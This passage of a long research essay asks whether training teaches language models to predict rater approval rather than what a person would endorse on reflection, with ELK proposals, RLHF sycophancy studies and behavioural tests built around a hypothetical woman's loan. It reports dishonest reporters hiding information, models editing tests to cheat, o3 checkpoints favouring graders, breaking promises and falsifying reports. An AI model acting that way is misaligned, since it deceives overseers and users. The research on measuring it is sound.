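| Complexity | It contains a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary | If the predictor works with atoms or fields, the dictionary may become longer than the model of human reasoning |
| Computing time | It has to repeat human reasoning for each question, while the translator reuses work the predictor has done | Human reasoning about the training cases may be quick, and finding the answer in a vast picture may be slow |
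| Using late steps of the predictor's calculation | It needs the finished video, while the translator can stop once the thief has the diamond | If the thief first fixes the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor supplies, while a dictionary fits one predictor | It can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
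| Inconsistency between similar cases | It reports tampering when people would notice and denies it in a nearly identical case when they would not | It can choose answers that look consistent to people |

These counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues thought that the penalty on computing time was more promising than their earlier proposals, and that their case against the consistency check was far from conclusive.

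The penalty on late steps works poorly in Maya's case. It depends on the predictor working out where the diamond is before working out what the camera will show. A language model can predict what anyone will write about Maya without first working out what she would endorse, so there may be no earlier step for the penalty to favour. A consistency check is easier to adapt. The developer could compare the model's answers about Maya with its answers about Nora, whose summary is identical but whose brother never did anything for her.

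In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and the objections to them. The centre gave prizes to 32 proposals and smaller awards to another 24, for a total of $274,000, but it had possible counterexamples even to the winners.

One group of proposals tries to favour a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening, by rewarding answers that change when the predictor's state changes. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, so it seems that developers could use this reward to pick out the direct translator.

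But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that a program uses to make random-looking choices. It lists the stories that a person would find consistent with the video and uses the seed to pick one. Its answers change whenever the predictor's state changes, but they carry no information about the diamond.

The same trick would work with Maya and Nora. Suppose the developer rewards a model for giving different answers about them, since their letters differ. The rater accepts both "she would keep her savings safe" and "she would lend him $10,000 and keep the rest". An approval predictor could give one answer if a woman's letters contain an even number of words and the other if the number is odd. The letters would then affect the answer, but not as evidence about either woman. A developer therefore has to check that the answer changes in the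 direction the evidence supports.

Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little. But a dishonest reporter could hide the information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Some entrants instead proposed penalising a reporter if its workings helped another system predict people. A reporter would escape this penalty if its simulator of people were too scrambled for any other system to use.

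Other proposals would penalise sudden jumps in answers. For example, a thief might put up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works only if similar situations have similar representations inside the predictor. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

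Training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the model extrapolates to the truth, suits preferences better. For Maya, the first rater might see one page, the next ten letters and the next all sixty. The model would learn how verdicts change as raters learn more, and would then predict the verdict of someone who knew everything relevant. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) develops a similar idea for language models. During training, the model is told how good the oversight is, across a range of qualities. In use, it is asked for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

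The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may learn to simulate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in training but still makes mistakes. Developers could attach a number to each level of care, so that the model has to learn the whole series. But the simplest way to predict such data may be to model the process that produced it, and that process never included an ideal evaluator. If someone enters a number meant to request one, the model has to interpret a number that never appeared in training, and might treat it as a typing error.

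With reflective preferences, the series may also lead to the wrong answer. Better-informed raters would stop making the mistake about the debt of care, because the letters correct it. But if all of them also believe that nobody really wants to lose $80,000, reading more letters may never correct that belief, and the model would then extrapolate towards a very well-informed rater who is still wrong about Maya.

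## What each kind of training rewards

A developer worried about her raters' shared mistakes can change who grades the model, what the grader sees and when the grader judges. She can have people write answers or choose between them, count users' thumbs-up ratings, use another language model as the grader, or delay grading until someone has reflected or seen what happened. These methods don't all give the highest score to the same answer about Maya's loan. Most experiments on them concern flattery, shopping or plain facts, so their results apply only partly to questions about what someone would want on reflection.

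### Copying what people write

In training by imitation, the writer's answer is the standard, and she writes it before the model has answered anything. If she has only Maya's one-page summary, she writes that Maya would keep her savings safe, and the model does best by predicting that sentence.

Imitation does not reward an answer that raters would accept but nobody would think of writing, such as the compromise of lending $10,000. It also preserves disagreement among writers. If three writers in ten suspect some family history behind the request and write that Maya would lend, a perfect imitator gives that answer three times in ten. Writers who had read all sixty pages would presumably give it more often, so the model would learn from better answers.

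Imitation offers less protection when a grader has picked the answers to imitate. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had models write several answers to each question, kept the answer with the highest score, and trained the models to copy it. In one experiment the answers recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers altered the preference labels to favour stereotyped recommendations, then trained ordinary reward models on those labels to score the answers. As they added more bias, the trained models' job recommendations became more stereotyped, and so did their film recommendations, which the training had not covered. This planted bias had nothing to do with reflection, but a shared dislike of lending to relatives could reach a model in the same way, through the choice of examples.

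### Choosing between two answers

When training uses comparisons, the rater picks between two finished answers straight away, and the reward model learns from her pick. Developers can give the reward model Maya's letters, but it still learns what to value from people who hadn't read them, so the answer "She would keep her savings safe" scores higher.

How far this changes a model depends partly on what the model answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In it, the probability of an answer y after training is

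new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward model's score, β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the model begins by answering "lend" at odds of 2.5 to 1, in line with its evidence about Maya, and the reward model scores "keep" two points higher. With β = 1, the odds in favour of "keep" become

0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96,

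so the model now answers "keep" about 75 per cent of the time. With β = 2 it does so 96 per cent of the time. Its evidence about Maya is the same as before. If it had started by answering "lend" 99 times in 100, training with β = 1 would have raised "keep" to only 7 per cent. Training of this kind does the most damage where a model wavers, and questions about what someone would want on reflection usually leave plenty of room for doubt.

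Shapira and colleagues use the formula to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. On a given prompt, training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(β r) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When training is light, the condition is that agreeing answers get the higher average score. The averages are taken over answers the model already gives, so training amplifies an existing tendency.

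The gap in scores comes from the raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. To find its direction, take the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer in each such pair, convert it to log-odds, and average. If the reward model can fit the choices, it favours agreement when the average is positive. A majority for agreement is not enough. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average is

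0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11,

and the reward model favours correction.

The mathematics holds for any trait an answer can have, so it applies to "gives the approval predictor's answer in a disagreement case" as well as to "agrees with the user". It also suggests how the better answer could win. An answer that quotes Maya's letter about the debt of care gives the rater information missing from the summary, and might win its comparisons by a wide margin. A few such answers could shift the average towards lending. But a rater who doesn't have the letters can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so training would reward both.

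It is unknown whether real reward models have such a gap on reflective questions, but many have one on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because it predicts both the rise and the fall.

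*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, using only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it above the right one in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers also lowered the reward models' accuracy, by 22.6 per cent on average. An honest answer about Maya may need to admit doubt, and reward models like these would probably give it a lower score for doing so.

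Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty on doubt by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Their tests mostly used questions with checkable answers, and answers about Maya are harder to sort into right and wrong.

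The human choices behind reward models look less biased than this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose as if they had made the request themselves, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. People often preferred the more agreeable answer where the user was right. Where the user made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

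These results count against the simple explanation that people prefer agreement and models learn that preference from them. But they are compatible with the audits of reward models. In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, so most of the pairs contain little information about agreement, whereas Shapira and colleagues deliberately compared answers that agree with the user to answers that correct them. A small bias in the data can still matter once training optimizes for high scores. The differences between datasets give some reason to think that the choice of raters and instructions matters, although the datasets also contain different questions.

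If a developer knows which user beliefs are false, she can penalize the model for agreeing with them, and Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To use this remedy on a model that predicts what raters will accept, she would have to know when raters are wrong about what the person would want on reflection, and in that case she could correct the labels.

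### Maya's thumbs-up this evening

If Maya rates the reply herself this evening, the cheerful answer, that she would lend the money and get it back within five years, still scores best. She knows about the debt of care but hasn't seen the accounts.

People tend to rate agreeable advice highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people read advice about an invented quarrel, and in the other they talked to a chatbot about a quarrel of their own. In both, they rated the sycophantic advice about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted its source more. In the live conversations, it also made them 25 per cent surer that they had been in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers measured these effects soon after the conversation,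 so nobody knows what the participants would have thought of the advice a month later.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time after a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than the one with no special instructions for satisfaction (an average of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41), respect and trust.

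The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, so the study doesn't show that ratings push a model towards ever more flattery. It also doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because it measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and people may have disliked the accurate version's manner. If manner is the problem, an endorsement predictor could still get good ratings when it gently tells Maya that she will lose her money.

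In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. These people tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose the other chatbots to report that their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a reasonable thing to want from a conversation, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot's predictions about a person are correct.

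Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower where there were signs, often including regret, that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted. Some of these users had apparently seen enough of the consequences to change their minds, whereas Maya gave her thumbs-up this evening, before she could see any.

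Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater then has the same misconceptions as the writer. An independent rater would not share Maya's faith in the restaurant, but would also know nothing about the debt of care. On questions like this, a developer who switches from users to independent raters therefore removes one source of error and introduces another.

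When users give no rating, a system has to guess from what they write whether it succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that served simulated shoppers and learned from the attempts that another component judged successful, based on the shoppers' replies. Some shoppers gave up but thanked the model warmly for its efforts. In three of five runs, the judging component mistook one to three of these farewells for successes on the first night. Those runs collapsed within a day and never recovered, and at least 96 per cent of what they learned came from failed attempts. The other two runs ended close to runs trained on the true outcomes.

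### What people say they value and what they reward

One possible safeguard is to ask people what matters to them and train the model to serve that. Researchers can compare such statements with ratings in PRISM, a public dataset. Participants first stated how important they found seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual or creative. They then rated up to four models' responses to each of their opening prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these responses, rated by 1,396 people.

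Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length went with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. People who gave a quality high priority did not clearly give higher ratings to responses with more of the text features the researchers used to measure it, such as numbers and names for factuality. They did give somewhat higher ratings to responses from models that other participants had found strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but a reward model trained on those ratings could easily learn to favour long answers instead.

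Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This suggests asking Maya about particular choices, such as whether she would still lend the money if she never got it back, as well as how much she values family or security.

Personal information did little to predict which responses people would prefer. At best, it raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the participants as a group raised it by 1.11. Most participants had only about six conversations, which is too few to estimate one person's habits well. Training on ratings like these mostly rewards a model for predicting the group. This is a problem for Maya because her case differs from most people's. Chen and colleagues studied tastes in responses, though, and did not ask anyone to learn more and reconsider in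 either the survey or the ratings.

### A language model with written principles

A language model can read all sixty pages in seconds, so using one as the grader removes the rater's most obvious limitation. The developer writes principles, and the grader scores each answer by them as soon as the model gives it. One principle might be that answers should reflect what the person would endorse on reflection. That principle doesn't specify what the person would endorse, so the grader has to work it out, just as the model does. The grader will score "lend" higher if it gives enough weight to the debt of care, but "keep" higher if it reads a principle about long-term wellbeing as a reason to protect people's savings.

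A grader can also reward what its principles discourage. Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into 329 separate criteria and used 89 of them. Three models scored answers on each criterion and also ranked whole answers under the constitution's guidance. The researchers then calculated from the rankings how much weight each criterion carried. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight on it was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The fault therefore varies between graders, and a developer can't assume that the next one will have it or be free of it.

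Because the weights were explicit, the researchers could replace Gemma's with a penalty. To test the models, they had a user say she liked or disliked a piece of work, then compared the models' ratings of it. Stronger penalties shrank the difference between the ratings in all three models, including on a kind of text the models had not trained on, but did not eliminate it.

To score sycophancy, the grader compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. It would be harder to write a criterion for detecting when a model predicts what raters will accept instead of what a person would want on reflection. The comparison would have to change the grader's information or beliefs, because a grader that is wrong about Maya can't mark an answer down for making the same mistake.

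Separate criteria may still keep some biases out of the reward. In the experiment with stereotyped jobs, a reward built from the criteria passed on much less of the planted bias than an ordinary reward model did. One criterion covered unequal treatment, but none could reward stereotyped recommendations as such. A developer could likewise give marks for using the letters and stating confidence, but none for recommending caution. Raters' caution might still affect the reward through a related criterion, such as avoiding harm.

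The wording of grading principles also affects sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. The instructions for supportiveness gave credit to responses that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with the emphasising instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of tests, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained with the suppressing instructions. Emphasising the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values.

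The effect was consistent but small, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were in the opposite direction. The result shows that a kindly worded principle can reward agreement by accident. In Maya's case, "respect her wishes" could easily come to mean "accept what she says tonight".

### Showing the grader what happened

A grader who rates a response early has to guess how things will turn out, and the model can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the grader the consequences before they rate the response. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes cruel, so a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result.

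The paper's main experiments concern shopping. A chatbot can see the features of three products, but the user can't. The user has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. *True utility* is −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

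The researchers trained Llama-2-7B in two ways, with a larger model playing both the user and the grader. When the grader rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71 because the chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When the grader was shown some of the consequences before rating, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

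They then had 200 people test versions of Llama-3-8B trained in these two ways. Each person chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
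| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that training on approval can produce answers people later reject. The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

Maya's loan has no equivalent of the 8K screen. Suppose a stranger grades the answers after reading a simulated outcome in which Maya lends the money, the restaurant closes and she gets nothing back. The stranger will probably mark "she would lend" down even harder than before, although Maya expected this and would do it again. Learning that the restaurant closed doesn't give the grader the information about Maya that the grader needed. Luck also affects judgments made after the outcome is known. If the restaurant unexpectedly thrives, Maya may be delighted with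 a decision she would not have approved of on the evidence she had.

The developer could instead simulate Maya looking back after the month and have the simulation grade the chatbot's answer. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation need not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so misleading her doesn't raise the chatbot's score. The method worked even when the simulator was the chatbot's own underlying model, with a true utility of 0.12. But a model can still score higher by learning the simulator's regular errors. If the simulator predicts that everyone regrets losing $80,000, the best-scoring answer is "keep", even if the real Maya wouldn't regret the loss. Such errors are a real danger because, as Pohl and colleagues found, models are bad at predicting how people change their minds.

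Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead brings the grader closer to the truth. When comparing two ways of acting, a grader who sees N steps of consequences misjudges the difference in utility by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from about 3.1 at ten steps to 0.05 at fifty. The proof holds the person's preferences fixed throughout. Reflection may change them, and then a longer view can mean consulting someone with different tastes, as with the Maya who has spent ten years in a restaurant kitchen.

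### Asking Maya after she has reflected

The remaining option is to let the real target person think before she judges. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 30 university participants discussed examples of an agent's behaviour with a language model. Twenty-one judged whether an agent picking apples was respectful to its neighbours, and nine judged what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma. The model suggested which features seemed to drive each person's judgments and which others she might consider. A second model used the conversation to predict her judgments of new cases, and was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version without the conversation.

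This setup rewards a prediction about the person herself, which is a large improvement on relying on a stranger with a summary. But the researchers scored both versions against judgments that participants gave after the conversation. If the model's suggestions changed those judgments, a predictor that had read the suggestions would have an advantage. The gain may therefore come from both a better understanding of each person and some influence over her. The study also lasted one session and covered the conduct of imaginary agents, not decisions about people's own lives.

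Longer contact with a model can change what people say they want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people had five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days. Their preference for talking to AI about personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and their preference for talking to humans fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. They may have learned that they liked talking to AI. Even so, a developer who assumes that their answers on the last day show what they wanted on the first would credit the model for satisfying a preference it had helped to create.

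Scoring a model on its forecasts also rewards it for influencing the answer, if it can. Suppose that Maya, left to herself, would lend eight times in ten. A model that forecasts 80 per cent without influencing her has an expected log loss of 0.50. If it instead persuades her until she is 99 per cent likely to lend, and forecasts 99 per cent, its expected loss is 0.06. Persuading her earns the better score even though the scoring rule is proper and the person is real.

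It therefore matters whether Maya grades the model's answer or gives her own. If she grades it, the model learns to write persuasive answers. The developer could instead hide the model's prediction from Maya while she goes through the reflection procedure without the model's help, then compare the prediction with the decision she states. A model that predicts approval gains little from this training, because nobody reads its answer and approves of it. It could still learn to predict what Maya is willing to *say*, which may differ from what she wants if, for instance, her brother will hear about it.

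The sealed comparison is slow and expensive, and it leaves out anyone who can no longer answer. None of the experiments described here trained a model this way on decisions about people's own lives, so for now only argument supports its advantage. Developers would probably have thousands of such answers at most, alongside far more ordinary ratings, which might still dominate what the model learns.

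### The setups in order

The table ranks the setups from strongest to weakest reward for the substitution. The order is a judgment about questions like Maya's, and it assumes that strangers have only the one-page summary. If they had read the letters, the first and third rows would move down.

| Rank | Setup | Who sets the score, on what evidence, and when | Best-scoring answer about the loan | Reason for the rank |
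|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparisons scored through a reward model | Strangers with the summary, at once; the reward model then stands in for them | Keep the savings safe | The raters lack the decisive fact, and training pushes the model towards their favourite answer and the reward model's own biases |
| 2 | The user's immediate rating | Maya, from memory and without the accounts, the same evening | Lend, and get the money back in five years | She knows about the debt of care, but she rewards pleasant mistakes about the restaurant |
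| 3 | Imitation of written answers | Strangers with the summary, before the model answers | Keep the savings safe, in most cases | The model copies the writers' errors, but also their disagreements, and has no reason to search for answers that merely win approval |
| 4 | A language model grading against principles | Another model with all the letters, at once | Lend or keep, depending on the grader and the wording | The grader has the evidence but may misread it, and the model can learn its habits |
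| 5 | Ratings after simulated consequences | A simulated Maya, after a simulated month | Whatever the simulation approves of | The model gains less by misleading the grader, but still gains by matching the simulator's errors |
| 6 | Ratings after real reflection | Maya, after the month, with the model's answer in front of her | Probably lend, expecting to lose it, unless the model has persuaded her otherwise | The right person judges with the right information, but the model can influence her |
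| 7 | Scoring against what she later says | Maya, after the month, without seeing the prediction | Lend, expecting to lose it, if she reads the accounts first | Approval of the model's answer plays no part, which leaves only the gap between what she says and what she would endorse |

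## Tests of behaviour that separate the two answers

A developer who has trained a model on questions like Maya's will want to know which predictor she has. If she tests it by counting how often it agrees with raters on questions held back from training, the test will favour the approval predictor. On the thousand questions described earlier, the approval predictor would match 98 per cent of the raters' answers and the endorsement predictor 90 per cent, so she would choose the approval predictor and think it was the more accurate model.

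A longer test would only make her more confident in the wrong conclusion. If she kept only the questions that raters find easy, both models would score close to 100 per cent. More careful raters would help, but any mistakes they still made would end up in both the answer key and the training labels. Højmark and colleagues raise the same worry about alignment tests in general, because a model that aims for its grader's approval can do well on those too.

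She can learn more by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the model's answer changes. She doesn't need to know the right answer to do this.

### Swapping the grader and swapping the letters

In a *grader swap*, a tester changes only the model's information about what the grader will accept. This should change an approval predictor's answer. In a *letter swap*, she changes only evidence about the target person that the grader can't see. She might replace Maya's letters with Nora's and keep the one-page summary that fits them both. This should change the answer of an endorsement predictor.

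Either swap can mislead her unless she takes some precautions:

- The grader's taste should carry no information about the person, or an honest model could reasonably follow it. The tester could tell the model that a coin toss decided which answers this grader accepts.
- The model has to believe that the grader sees only the summary. Otherwise an approval predictor would follow the letters too, because it would expect the grader to follow them.
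- Some letter swaps should change only irrelevant details, such as the colour of the brother's car. An endorsement predictor should ignore these, but a model that uses the letters as a random seed would not.

The tester also needs questions on which the two kinds of model would disagree, and they would agree on most questions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) shows one way to look for such disagreements. The researchers fitted models of each participant's preferences to that participant's choices. They then favoured pairs of options on which two of these models disagreed and one made a confident prediction, and the participant rated the models' predictions. For Maya, the tester would need one model that predicts from the letters and another that imitates the rater.

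Imitating a particular rater seems feasible. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict an annotator's next choice between two chatbot answers after seeing up to eight of that person's past judgments. The best versions were up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that judged without examples from the annotator. Annotators' spoken explanations of their choices helped most, while records of how they had used the screen often made the predictions worse.

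Medical chatbot researchers have built rough equivalents of both swaps for related behaviour. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests for flattery with a simulated user who presses for an inferior treatment, chooses the right one, or expresses no preference, while the clinical facts stay the same. The version in which the user is right matters because agreeing with her is then not a fault. A grader swap likewise needs some cases in which the grader's taste matches the letters.

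*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) varied patients' statements of what they wanted in a fully crossed design, which tests every combination of factors. Crossing the two swaps this way would show whether a model still uses the letters when it expects the grader to dislike what they imply. The patients' preferences were stated openly, though, so the models did not have to infer them. The first run was also small. The researchers obtained 22 usable cases from 98,759 clinical notes and used no more than two in either phase.

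### Reading a mixed result

Suppose a tester invents 200 people. Each has a set of letters, a one-page summary and a relative who wants a loan. For the grader swap, she writes letters with evidence on both sides, such as an old debt of care and an earlier loan that the relative never repaid. When the model believes that the grader favours lending, it answers "lend" for 62 per cent of the people. When it believes that the grader favours keeping the money, it answers "lend" for 38 per cent. The shift is 24 points, and the margin for a 95 per cent interval is

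1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 points either way. This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because the same 200 people appear in both, a paired analysis would usually give a narrower interval. Asking about Maya 200 times would give a similar margin, but the result would apply only to her loan.

In the letter swap, the tester does not mention the grader's taste. The model answers "lend" for 70 per cent of the people when their letters plainly favour lending and for 40 per cent when they plainly favour refusing. The shift is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 9.3 points.

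Both shifts are clearly different from zero, so the model is neither a pure endorsement predictor nor a pure approval predictor. The shift from the letters is 6 points larger than the shift from the grader, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the result doesn't show that the letters have more influence. The sizes of the shifts also depend on how strongly the tester worded each change, and a more emphatic grader or vaguer letters could reverse their order. Dividing 24 by 54 and calling the model 44 per cent an approval predictor would therefore be meaningless.

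An average shift of 24 points could come from two different patterns. If 80 of the 200 loans are large enough to look reckless, the grader swap might shift the answers by 60 points on those and not at all on the other 120. This would fit a model that learned to follow raters only where their labels differed from what people would endorse. Or the swap might shift every answer by a modest amount. The tester can distinguish the two by averaging the shifts for large and small loans separately.

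Despite the coin toss, the model may have treated the grader's taste as a hint about the person. To check this, the tester can attribute the same taste to someone who will not grade the answer. If "lend" still shifts by 20 points, only about 4 points of the original shift come from the grader's role. If it shifts by 3 points, about 21 do.

She can also repeat the letter swap with a grader who has read all the letters. If the shift rises from 30 points to 60, the model could already use the letters well but used them less when the grader couldn't see them. If it stays at 30, the model is probably just poor at working out what the letters imply.

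| Answers change in the grader swap? | Answers change in the letter swap? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes, in the direction the evidence supports | Endorsement predictor |
| Yes | No | Approval predictor |
| Yes | Yes | A mixture, or a model that takes the grader's taste as evidence about the person |
| No | No | Poor reading of the letters, a fixed habit such as caution about money, or changes that the model did not notice or believe |

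### Training two copies to hold opposite beliefs

The easiest way to run a grader swap is to state in the prompt what the grader prefers, but a capable model may not believe this or may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research show a model choosing what users want because it guesses that the real graders will reward this. In July 2026 they published a method called *contrastive synthetic document finetuning* (Contrastive SDF), which changes a model's beliefs through training rather than through the prompt.

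A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos, style guides and other documents about an imaginary world. In one such world, OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. In another, these preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of a model on each world, using about 9,200 documents per copy, and give both copies the same programming tasks. The documents describe what graders and leaders want but never show an AI system acting on it, so the copies have no examples of this to imitate.

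The *grader gap* compares how often the two copies use a feature f, such as list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party wants the opposite − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite and the other party wants f.

If one copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. The researchers convert rates to log-odds before averaging across tasks, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

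The method needs an opposing party because of belief transfer, in which a model infers one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers trained models to please a particular party, then tested them with documents about one party at a time. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not use the shift to tell whom a model was trying to please.

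Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. The four parties were the grader, the leadership, the users of coding assistants and an invented European law.

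Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three other parties. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the training did more than make the model readier to obey anyone it read about. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two others.

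The researchers then tested honesty. In Broken Promises Coding, the model needs administrator rights to use a tool that the task requires, which it gets only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint on a task in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

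Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Comparing just one copy with the original model would have confused this effect with the effect of beliefs about the grader.

The researchers checked the measurement on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

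They also trained three control models from gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly showed whom each model had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model, for instance, had a gap of 81 points when graders and users disagreed. But on the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame the control model, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. That is plausible, because the training did move the gap towards users. Still, one cannot tell from the sign of a gap alone what a model has learned to do.

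A gap near zero is also hard to interpret. The grader's preferences may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have failed to recall the documents while working. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Random variation seems less worrying, since five repeats of one setting, using an earlier recipe and largely overlapping documents, differed by at most 6 points. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which may detect that the beliefs were planted.

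### A version for questions about preferences

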